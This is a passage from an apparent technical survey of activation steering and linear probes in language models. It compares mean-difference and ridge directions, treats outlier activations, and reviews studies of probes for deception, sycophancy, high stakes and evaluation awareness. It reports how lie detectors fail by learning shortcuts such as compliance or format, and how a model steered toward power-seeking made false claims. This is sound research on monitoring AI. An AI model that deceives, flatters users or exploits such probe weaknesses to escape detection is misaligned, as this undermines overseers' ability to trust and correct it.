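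Median of means, quantum entropy scoring and a method that prunes each coordinate separately all performed worse than Lee–Valiant, and most gave almost the same results as the corrupted mean. Applying the robust estimators to the paired differences instead of to each class usually made them less effective. This is surprising because pairing should remove variation unrelated to the behaviour.

With more data (8,068 training pairs), the results varied less between runs, but the corruption did about as much harm as before, and Lee–Valiant still removed only part of it. The formula for $v$ predicts this, because the term $e\,o$ depends on the share of corrupted pairs, not their number.

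### A few very long differences

The tolerance for 10–20% corruption depends on the corrupted differences being about as long as the genuine ones. If they are $k$ times as long and perpendicular to $d$, the turn is given by

$$\tan\theta=\frac{e\,k}{1-e}.$$

With 10% corruption, the vector turns by 6 degrees for $k=1$, 48 degrees for $k=10$ and 80 degrees for $k=50$. The ten-pair example also has 10% corruption, since one pair in ten is unusual, but that pair's difference is 50 times as long as the others.

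Moderately long differences occur in real data. In the Gemma 3 27B case mentioned earlier, from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, the concept was a tendency to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Each direction was the average of 500 differences, from five pairs of instructions and 100 questions. Scaling the differences to length one raised that concept's score by 6.54 points on a 100-point scale. Scores improved for 12 of the 20 concepts, and none fell by more than one point.

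If scaling made no difference, 12 or more improvements out of 20 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One gain was large and all the losses were small, which is better evidence that scaling helps. This suggests that scaling is a low-risk precaution in this model, though it matters for only a few concepts.

The paper proposes a diagnostic that needs no steering experiments, the coefficient of variation of the lengths:

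$$\text{CV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the lengths}}{\text{average length}} .$$

An ordinary average weights each pair by the length of its difference, so a high coefficient means that a few pairs count for much more than the others. In Gemma 3 27B, the correlation between this coefficient and the benefit of scaling was 0.65, but with only 20 concepts, one large gain could account for much of it.

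The paper recommends scaling by default only in Gemma 3 27B, because the diagnostic failed in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best vector found for each concept also supports this recommendation, since the ordinary average produced it for 14 of the 20 concepts in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 5 in Gemma 3 27B.

The diagnostic also doesn't measure where the long differences point. Suppose 25 of 500 differences are ten times as long as the others, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.35. If the long differences point in the same direction as the rest, they don't change the direction of either average, but if they are perpendicular to it, they turn the ordinary average by 28 degrees and the scaled average by 3.

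Differences that point in an unusual direction aren't necessarily errors. The same paper reports the effect of dropping pairs of instructions whose directions differed from the majority. For the concept "hallucinating", this raised the score by 3.2 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 3 27B, it lowered the score by 1.3 points in comparisons at the same layer and strength, apparently because the dropped pairs had added useful variety.

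Neither set of experiments tests what happens when massive activations distort a direction. Corrupted texts can differ slightly from genuine ones on thousands of coordinates, while massive activations affect only a few, so a method that works on one problem may fail on the other. Pruning each coordinate separately did little for corrupted texts, but it could easily remove a rare extreme value. Lee–Valiant worked well on most corrupted texts, but it measures distance from an estimated centre, which massive activations could shift if they occur in many examples.

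### Steering strength at tokens with massive activations

Even a perfect direction can do damage if massive activations distort the steering strength. The same multiplier has different effects in different models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-8B needed much smaller multipliers than Qwen-7B, between 5 and 25, and suggests that Qwen's longer activations may be the reason. Researchers often correct for this by tying the push to the length of the activations:

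$$h'=h+c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales the push to activation length in order to compare models of different sizes, because activations tend to be longer in larger models. Xenos and colleagues scale the push to the length of each steered token's own activation.

In the earlier calculation for LLaMA2-7B, an ordinary activation has a length of about 32, and one with massive activations about 2,968. With $c=0.1$, the push is 3.2 at an ordinary token and 297 at the extreme one. If the direction is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates, a push of 297 adds about 4.6 to each, when a typical value is 0.2. The next normalization shrinks everything at that token, but the ordinary coordinates are still about 0.1 afterwards, instead of 0.004 without the push.

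The relative change at this token is the same as at any other. But the token normally supplies nearly the same vector in every text, and many attention heads use it as a sink, so the change could affect later tokens. The push can also remain after the massive activations are gone, because a block near the end of the network cancels those extreme values by adding their opposites, but nothing comparable cancels the push. The push would then be about nine times as long as an ordinary activation.

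Using the average activation length at a layer to scale the push creates a different error. In a text of 20 tokens with one extreme token, the average length is about 179, so every ordinary token gets a push 5.6 times as strong as intended. In a text of 100 tokens, the factor is 1.9. The median length is about 32 in both. Using the median and leaving extreme tokens unsteered would avoid both problems. Steering only the generated text doesn't always avoid extreme tokens, because a generated full stop can also have massive activations.

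Some steering methods set the angle of the activation instead of the size of the push. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six ways of steering in seven models. Probes detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well when every activation was scaled to length one, while the length alone was almost useless for detecting them. This supports steering by angle, but such methods treat extreme tokens very differently from a fixed push. If the direction is perpendicular to the activation, a fixed push of 16 turns an ordinary activation in the LLaMA2-7B example by 27 degrees and the extreme one by 0.3 degrees. In the same case, a method that gives every activation the same cosine similarity with the concept direction turns both by the same angle.

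To reach a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction without changing the activation's length, the method must shrink everything perpendicular to that direction to 71% of its size, including any massive activations there. Aparin and Gaintseva found that models steered this strongly often became much worse at predicting ordinary text. When they let the activation grow by 20%, the perpendicular part kept 86% of its size. This reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept. They suggest that the extra length leaves room for other information. Preserving massive activations might be part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

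### Side effects from a separable part of the vector

The angle between an estimated direction and the clean one doesn't fully determine how much the error harms the model's behaviour, because errors in some directions do much less harm than errors in others. Even a mean difference estimated from clean data can contain a component that contributes little to the intended behaviour but causes many of the side effects.

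Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found such a part when steering the query vectors of attention heads instead of the residual stream. Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes how strongly it matches token $a$ relative to token $b$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{m}}\;r\cdot(k_a-k_b),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the tokens' key vectors and $m$ is their number of coordinates. Steering can therefore draw attention away from tokens the model needs. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards seeking power, it sometimes claimed that a maths problem didn't give a price that was plainly in the text. Such false claims appeared in 11% of its answers.

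Their method, key-orthogonal projection, uses ordinary tasks to find the tokens that receive most of each head's attention. It then finds the main directions in which these tokens' keys differ from those of other tokens, and removes those directions from the steering vector. It does this only in the 20% of heads where steering is most likely to divert attention. In the maths test, the method reduced the false claims to 1% and left the power-seeking score almost unchanged, at 2.43 compared with 2.50.

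Luo and colleagues steered only those heads towards truthfulness, using the retained and removed parts of the vector separately to find out what each does. They measured general ability as the average accuracy on a commonsense test and a maths test.

| Vector added | Truthfulness score | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Retained part | 53.5 | 66.9 |
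| Removed part | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the retained part | 52.3 | 28.2 |

The retained part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and only 21% of its loss in general ability. Its shorter length does not explain the benefit. In a separate test that steered all the heads, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors to the same length as the projected ones. The shortened vectors gave almost the same truthfulness as the projected ones (64.5 against 64.1) but much lower general ability (36.4 against 62.6).

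This is good evidence that the side effects are separable in query vectors, although the breakdown covers only one model and one behaviour. The finding may not hold for the residual stream, where a push alters queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks at once. The role of massive activations is also unclear. In heads that use an attention sink, the sink is one of the tokens that receive the most attention, so the method may work partly by protecting it.

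Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for harmful directions in the residual stream. They defined a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a suitable word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then calculated how sharply this loss curves as the steering vector changes. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small error $\delta$ in the vector adds

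$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

to the loss, beyond the part that is proportional to $\delta$. For sentiment and sycophancy, the curvature in the sharpest direction was between 50 and 3,727 times that in the flattest, depending on the model and layer. Two errors of the same length can therefore have very different effects.

Azizi and colleagues removed the 15 sharpest directions from the mean difference. These made up 1–5% of its squared length, so the vector turned by at most 13 degrees. The probability of the first word barely changed, but the generated text improved in all nine tests on sentiment and all ten on sycophancy. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. The gains for sycophancy were much smaller, between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the larger of two evaluations. There, the correction mostly limited the harm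 from a vector that tended to steer the model the wrong way. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, removing 5 directions worked best and removing 25 made the results worse.

The sharp directions differed from those with the most variance. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions for sentiment with the 15 highest-variance principal components on ordinary text. The two sets overlapped about as much as random sets would, although an average over 15 directions could hide a partial overlap with a single outlier dimension. Removing the high-variance components from the steering vector weakened the intended effect, while removing the sharp directions preserved it. Masking outlier dimensions, which often account for most of the variance, may therefore leave these side effects in place.

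## Does the direction that detects a concept best also steer best?

The theory of filters and patterns predicts that the discriminant direction detects a concept best and the mean difference steers best. Experiments mostly support the weaker claim that the best steering direction is usually closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, though it isn't always the mean difference itself.

### Early comparisons

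*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes how to make models answer more truthfully by steering the outputs of selected attention heads. It considers two directions for each head, the probe weights and the mean difference. The size of the shift is a multiple of the activations' standard deviation along the chosen direction. Sadeghi and Becker cite the paper among earlier comparisons in which the mean difference steered better.

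The choice of scale may have contributed to that result. Activations vary at least as much along the mean difference as along the discriminant direction, so scaling by the standard deviation usually produces a larger shift along the mean difference. In the earlier example with within-class variances of 1 and 100, the standard deviation is about 7.1 along the mean difference and 1.1 along the discriminant direction, so the same multiplier moves the activation about six times as far along the mean difference.

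Marks and Tegmark prompted LLaMA-2 models with two labelled statements about the meaning of Spanish words, followed by a third. They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along directions they had estimated from other kinds of text. The table gives the normalized indirect effect of shifting false statements toward true, where 1 means that the model labels them true as confidently as it does true statements.

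| Training texts | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

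The mean difference had the larger effect in all ten comparisons, although the probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the reverse test, which made true statements look false, logistic regression had the larger effect in three of ten comparisons, all in the 70B model. The last row is surprising because its training texts differ in how likely their final word is, not in truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this direction worked because the true Spanish statements were also more likely.

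Here, too, the scale favoured the mean difference. Since one push had to close the gap in score between the average false and true statements, a probe vector at an angle $\varphi$ to the mean difference had the length

$$\lVert d_{\text{mean}}\rVert\cos\varphi ,$$

so the probe vector is shorter, and its component along the mean difference is only $\cos^2\varphi$ of the full length. If nothing but this component mattered, an angle of 66 degrees would reduce the effect to 17%, which is the ratio of 0.13 to 0.77. At equal length, the same angle would leave 41%.

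*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that the mean difference affected the output most. It reflected each activation across a plane perpendicular to the probe's unit-length weights $w$, through the average activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h-2\,\big[w\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,w .$$

This moves the activation only slightly if activations vary little along $w$, so the test again gives low-variance directions a smaller push.

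The choice between the two estimators matters little when they give nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine similarity between the two directions for compassion was 0.98 and 0.99 in two models. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model but 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more.

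### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Giving all directions the same length doesn't make the comparison fair either, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at the same side effect $K$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, which they measured on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences.

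Suppose that, at the same length, direction A raises a behaviour score by 0.4 with $K=0.004$ and direction B raises it by 0.3 with $K=0.001$. A has the larger effect, but B is better at equal side effects. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so halving the push along A reduces $K$ to 0.001 and its effect to about 0.2, compared with 0.3 for B.

Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. They estimated each direction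 on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

They tested 13 members of the ridge family, plus the mean difference. The ridge constants ranged from 0.001 to 1,000 times the average within-class variance per coordinate,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{D},$$

where the trace adds up the variances of all $D$ coordinates. For each direction they steered at six strengths and interpolated the effect at a small fixed $K$, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept.

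The table shows which ridge constants worked best, in multiples of $\tau$. A range covers all the values within one standard error of the best.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best ridge for detection | Best ridge for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 1–3 | 316 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 1 | 100–316 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3–1 | 32 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3 | 32 |
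| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3 | 32 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1 | 10–32 |

In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected best. At the mean difference, detection AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. The contrast between detection and steering was clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference detected truthfulness and sentiment with AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.63 but still steered both.

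For truthfulness, the direction with a ridge of $\tau$ was among the best probes but had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. No direction steered clearly better than the mean difference. The largest gain, 9.6% in Qwen, fell just short of the 10% minimum that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than either. With the ridge chosen on one part of the test data and the effect measured on another, the gain over the mean difference was 27–56%.

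A simple linear model explains most of the pattern. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference. If $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which the direction $w_\lambda$ reaches the fixed side effect, its steering effect relative to the mean difference should be

$$\frac{S_\lambda}{S_{\text{mean}}}\approx\frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\text{mean}}}\cos(w_\lambda,d_{\text{mean}}).$$

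The best probes had a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference. The side-effect limit allowed steering along them to be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference, which was not enough to compensate for the low cosine. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in every case. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so part of their effect came from components perpendicular to the mean difference.

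### How stable the result is

The sentiment gain depends largely on which texts the direction comes from. The directions originally came from the last token of a review's first 120 words, but steering acted at the end of a shorter prompt with a different ending. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that appeared only in the steering prompt. The table shows steering effects relative to that of the mean difference, which is set to 1.

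| Concept and model | Ridge of $\tau$, original texts | Ridge of $\tau$, matched texts | Best ridge, original texts | Best ridge, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
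| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The exception is truthfulness in Gemma, where a strong covariance correction now beat the mean difference. But the mean difference's effect had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratio of 1.87 mostly reflects a poor baseline. Even here, the best ridge was larger for steering than for detection.

That ordering also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The best steering direction still had a ridge of at least $3\tau$ when the permitted side effect was four times larger or smaller. But for truthfulness, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference at some layers and not others. For sentiment, it did so at every layer where the mean difference steered, but these tests used the original, unmatched texts.

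Both measures depend on the probabilities of given answers or words, which may change without changing what the model writes. Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards saying "I don't know" and counted how often they said it. On questions that a model answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference had a clear advantage only in Llama, where it raised abstention by 44 percentage points, compared with 32 for the best probe. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and 18 points for both methods in Gemma.

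### Evidence from other tasks

Emneby and colleagues also varied the ridge constant in their birth-year test, which replaces one person's component along a direction with another person's. This swap had no effect along the unpenalized direction. Without a swap, the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the other person's decade was 13.7. Swapping along the best ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for this swap.

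Increasing the ridge further made the result worse. For a numerical concept, a very large ridge gives the direction whose entries are each coordinate's covariance with the target. This direction is the counterpart of the mean difference. An intermediate direction was therefore best, as it was for sentiment with the original texts.

However, this test moves the activations by different amounts along different directions. Their standard deviation was about 0.14 along the unpenalized direction and 1.96 along the best ridge direction, so a typical swap moved them about 13 times as far along the ridge direction. Emneby and colleagues chose natural values because unnatural ones can activate pathways the model never normally uses. Their test establishes whether ordinary variation along a direction affects the output, but not how well a larger change along it would steer the model.

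Testing a probe on new data may not reveal that its direction steers poorly. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalized direction had less than a tenth of the ridge direction's prediction error on held-out data but almost no causal effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise describes a direction that detected truth perfectly but had no steering effect at small strengths in two settings. In one of them, a model that never answered a rival truthfully before steering still gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength.

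A low probe score can also suggest that a direction won't steer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated a direction for giving in to a user's objections in each of three models. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while ablating the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. But each score comes from a different model, and three models are too few to establish a threshold. Gemma's mean difference steers even though it would have failed any such threshold.

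The mean difference can be a better probe than it is in Gemma. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the plain mean difference on the same questions about misconceptions and found AUROCs of 0.72–0.91 across 11 models. Projecting the activations onto a few directions along which they vary with the label raised the AUROC by 0.03–0.08. In that subspace, comparing an activation's distances to the two class averages worked about as well as a trained probe.

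Fel and colleagues tested the path from filter to pattern in an image classifier. They trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so it could classify them from the background alone. To discourage this, they estimated a direction for the background and penalized the classifier during training for depending on that direction. They then measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified worst.

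The candidate directions were the unit vectors $v$ that maximize

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma ,$$

where $R^2$ and $V$ are again the squared correlation with the label and the variance of the score. A value of $\gamma=0$ gives the discriminant direction, $\gamma=1$ gives the mean difference, and very large values give the first principal component. Setting the derivative to zero shows that for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 the solution belongs to the ridge family, with

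$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V(v).$$

Both studies therefore follow the same path up to the mean difference, but the bird experiment continues beyond it.

Accuracy was only 61–63% at the discriminant end, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe and about 90% for the mean difference. Results stayed about the same for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, apart from a 1.5-point gain near $\gamma = 1.5$ for one type of classifier. They then fell as the direction approached the first principal component.

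This result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker that the best detector is a poor direction for an intervention. However, the best region here is at or slightly beyond the mean difference, whereas steering often worked best slightly before it. The tasks are too different to settle this disagreement, since applying a penalty while training an image classifier isn't steering. In a language model with massive activations, going beyond the mean difference would be risky because it turns the direction further towards the coordinates with the most variance.

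### Covariance correction or outlier removal?

The value of $\tau$ was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A ridge constant of 1 is therefore about $100\tau$ in Llama. At that level, steering works well and the direction is close to the mean difference. In Gemma, the same constant is less than $0.0003\tau$, which is below the range that Sadeghi and Becker tested. Comparing results for a fixed ridge constant across models requires knowing $\tau$ for each model.

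Expressing the ridge in multiples of $\tau$ solves that problem, but outliers can still dominate $\tau$. Suppose one of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates holds half of the total variance. Its variance is then $2{,}048\tau$, and the others average about $0.5\tau$. Apart from overall scale, a ridge of $\lambda$ multiplies each coordinate's weight in the plain mean difference by $\lambda/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the coordinate's variance. The table also includes a coordinate with a moderate variance of $20\tau$.

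| Ridge | Ordinary coordinate ($0.5\tau$) | Moderately variable ($20\tau$) | Outlier dimension ($2{,}048\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 67% | 5% | 0.05% |
| $10\tau$ | 95% | 33% | 0.5% |
| $100\tau$ | 99.5% | 83% | 5% |
| $316\tau$ | 99.8% | 94% | 13% |
| Mean difference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $100\tau$, the correction nearly removes the outlier dimension and hardly changes the ordinary coordinates. The ridge may therefore do little except remove outliers throughout the best range for steering, $10\tau$ to $316\tau$. If so, the gain from an intermediate direction would be evidence for masking a few coordinates, not for correcting the whole direction for covariance.

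Gemma's results are compatible with this explanation. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that its mean difference contains a large component that helps neither to detect the concept nor to steer. For truthfulness, the direction estimated with a ridge of $10\tau$ had 1.07 times the mean difference's effect, while the linear model predicted 0.53 times. If that ridge direction contained only the useful part of the mean difference, about half of the mean difference's squared length would come from the useless component. An irrelevant outlier dimension could produce such a component, but so could ordinary variation in topic or style.

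The birth-year data may also contain outliers. The best direction had only a small component along the first principal component, whose variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times the variance along the best direction. If the extreme tokens had the massive activations described earlier for LLaMA2-7B, about 23 of them among the 8,000 names would be enough to produce the first component's variance. These tokens could be the full stops in names ending in "Jr.", because the first full stop often has massive activations in this model.

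Comparing two standard estimators can't distinguish between the explanations, because their preprocessing may already handle outliers. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probe uses standardized activations, so even an extreme coordinate has a variance of 1. None of these studies repeats the ridge sweep with outlier dimensions masked or with robust averages, and apparently no other published experiment does either.

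Such an experiment would run the full sweep four times on the same examples: with all coordinates or with outlier dimensions masked, and in each case with ordinary or robust class averages. The choice of coordinates to mask, the control and the matching of side effects can follow the earlier test for outlier dimensions. The sweep adds three requirements:

1. The ridge should be a multiple of the median variance, because masking an outlier changes the average variance and would shift the whole scale.
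2. The directions should come from the same kind of text and the same token as the steering, since mismatched texts created much of the apparent gain for sentiment.
3. One set of examples should serve for choosing the ridge and another for measuring the result.

If outliers explain the gain, the masked mean difference should steer about as well as the best intermediate direction, and its AUROC in Gemma should rise well above 0.60. Adding a covariance correction should then help little. If the covariance of ordinary coordinates matters, an intermediate direction should still steer best after masking.

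The runs with robust averages would help identify the type of outlier. If robust averages improve steering without masking, the damage probably comes from extreme values in a small share of examples. If only masking helps, the more likely cause is a coordinate that varies widely across most examples, which trimming a few examples can't fix.

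## Which directions still work on new data?

Researchers often test a concept direction on held-out examples from the same dataset they used to estimate it. A direction can score well on this test without representing the concept, because other features that correlate with the label in the training examples usually correlate with it in the held-out examples too.

### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

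Suppose an outlier dimension takes an extreme positive value in a share $p_1$ of the positive examples and $p_0$ of the negative ones, and is zero otherwise. Used alone as a detector, it has

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{p_1-p_0}{2}.$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the last token of a text can have an outlier activation when the text is a single sentence ending in a full stop. If 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones are single sentences of this kind, a direction that separates texts only by this outlier has an AUROC of 0.90. Testing on more held-out texts from the same source would give about the same result. The AUROC would be 0.50 on a dataset where these sentences are equally common in both classes, and 0.10 if the percentages were reversed.

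Wording and format create the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes it is being tested. If all test prompts look like benchmark questions and all ordinary prompts look like casual requests, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from format alone. Including both formats in both classes prevents this. The paper also matches the distribution of text lengths across classes, since a probe could use length instead.

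Lie detectors can depend on a less visible shortcut, compliance with instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates earlier probes, most of which have AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on its main dataset. On a test that separates truth from compliance, all but one scored below 0.5, and the exception was a probe whose scores were inverted throughout. An AUROC below 0.5 means a probe tends to rank examples in the wrong order, which suggests these probes had mostly learned compliance.

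The test dataset can affect results far more than the type of probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 28 datasets and tested on a 29th, with each dataset left out in turn. The best probe type averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the seven left-out datasets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 on held-out examples from datasets used in training. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets, but only about 0.01 across random splits. A small error bar from random splits is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will perform on new datasets.

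Probes can lose most of their advantage over a simple baseline on new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency averaged 0.587 on familiar collections of texts and 0.379 on new ones, on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes this to probes learning the language and topic of the texts.

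### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio used the same model and procedure to test detection and steering on new data. They estimated directions for deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the mean difference and logistic regression. They also compared three ways of combining a text's tokens: taking the last token, averaging over tokens, and taking a weighted average whose weights the probe learns during training (attention pooling). They used attention pooling only with logistic regression, which left five probes.

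The new texts differed from the training data to varying degrees. For deception, one set had 54 examples with identical answers, and only the preceding scenario made them honest or deceptive, much as in the training data. The other set had 742 role-played replies with differing answers. For high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio trained on single synthetic requests and tested on 2,984 real conversations. For sycophancy, they kept the training template but changed the subject to arithmetic. The table shows the AUROCs.

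| Test texts | Mean difference, last token | Mean difference, average | Logistic, last token | Logistic, average | Logistic, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, familiar | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception, identical answers | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes, familiar | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
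| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, familiar | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression detects deception and high stakes best on new data, while the mean difference detects sycophancy best. The evidence for high stakes is good. For deception, logistic regression leads only on the role-played replies, where its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the best mean difference. The intervals for sycophancy also overlap.

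Whether logistic regression or the mean difference works better depends more on the pooling method than on the behaviour. With averaging, logistic regression did better on three of the four new test sets, including arithmetic. With the last token, the mean difference did better on three and nearly tied on the fourth. Sycophancy looks like an exception mainly because it is best detected at the last token, where the mean difference does well.

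The probes also lost more practical value than AUROC shows. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of low-stakes texts, the attention probe caught 94% of high-stakes texts of the familiar kind but only 7% of high-stakes real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would do better, since earlier probes on 70-billion-parameter models reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on both the role-played replies and the real conversations. But in a direct comparison they cite, the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion one, a difference too small to explain a gap of about 0.2.

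The probes' sycophancy scores may come partly from detecting whether a reply repeats the user's claim. A sycophantic reply repeats a false claim, but 29% of the non-sycophantic training replies also repeat the user's claim, because it is true. A probe that detected only repetition would score those 29% the same as the sycophantic replies and rank the rest correctly, for an AUROC of $0.71+0.29/2$, or 0.855. If the arithmetic set has the same mix, the best probe's 0.879 is barely better than detecting repetition alone. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this.

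### Reported judgement and generated text

Bajwa and Poesio steered with three of the five directions, leaving out the two from the last token. They steered layers 11–15 for deception and layers 6–10 for the other behaviours, and scaled the strength so that 1 closes the gap between the class averages. The next table gives the results at strength 2. The first three columns of numbers show the normalized indirect effect on the model's yes-or-no judgement of a text. The last two show a language-model judge's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how strongly the behaviour appeared in newly written replies.

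| Test texts | Judgement, mean difference | Judgement, logistic | Judgement, attention | Replies, unsteered | Replies, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, familiar | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 | not judged | not judged |
| Deception, identical answers | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| High stakes, familiar | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 4.08 | 7.54 |
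| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Sycophancy, familiar | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.40 | near 0 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The mean difference changed the model's judgement most for deception and high stakes, and the attention direction changed it most for sycophancy. The comparison favours the mean difference in two ways. First, the vector needed to close the gap between classes is shorter along a probe direction than along the mean difference, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. Second, Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by how well the mean difference worked there. The attention direction's lead for sycophancy is more notable because it had neither advantage.

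In many cases the model's judgement changed while the text it wrote hardly did, and sometimes the two changed in opposite directions. On the deception set with identical answers, the logistic direction made the model slightly less likely to call a text deceptive, but the average deception score of its own replies rose from 2.12 to 3.54. Each score averages only 24 replies, so small changes may be noise.

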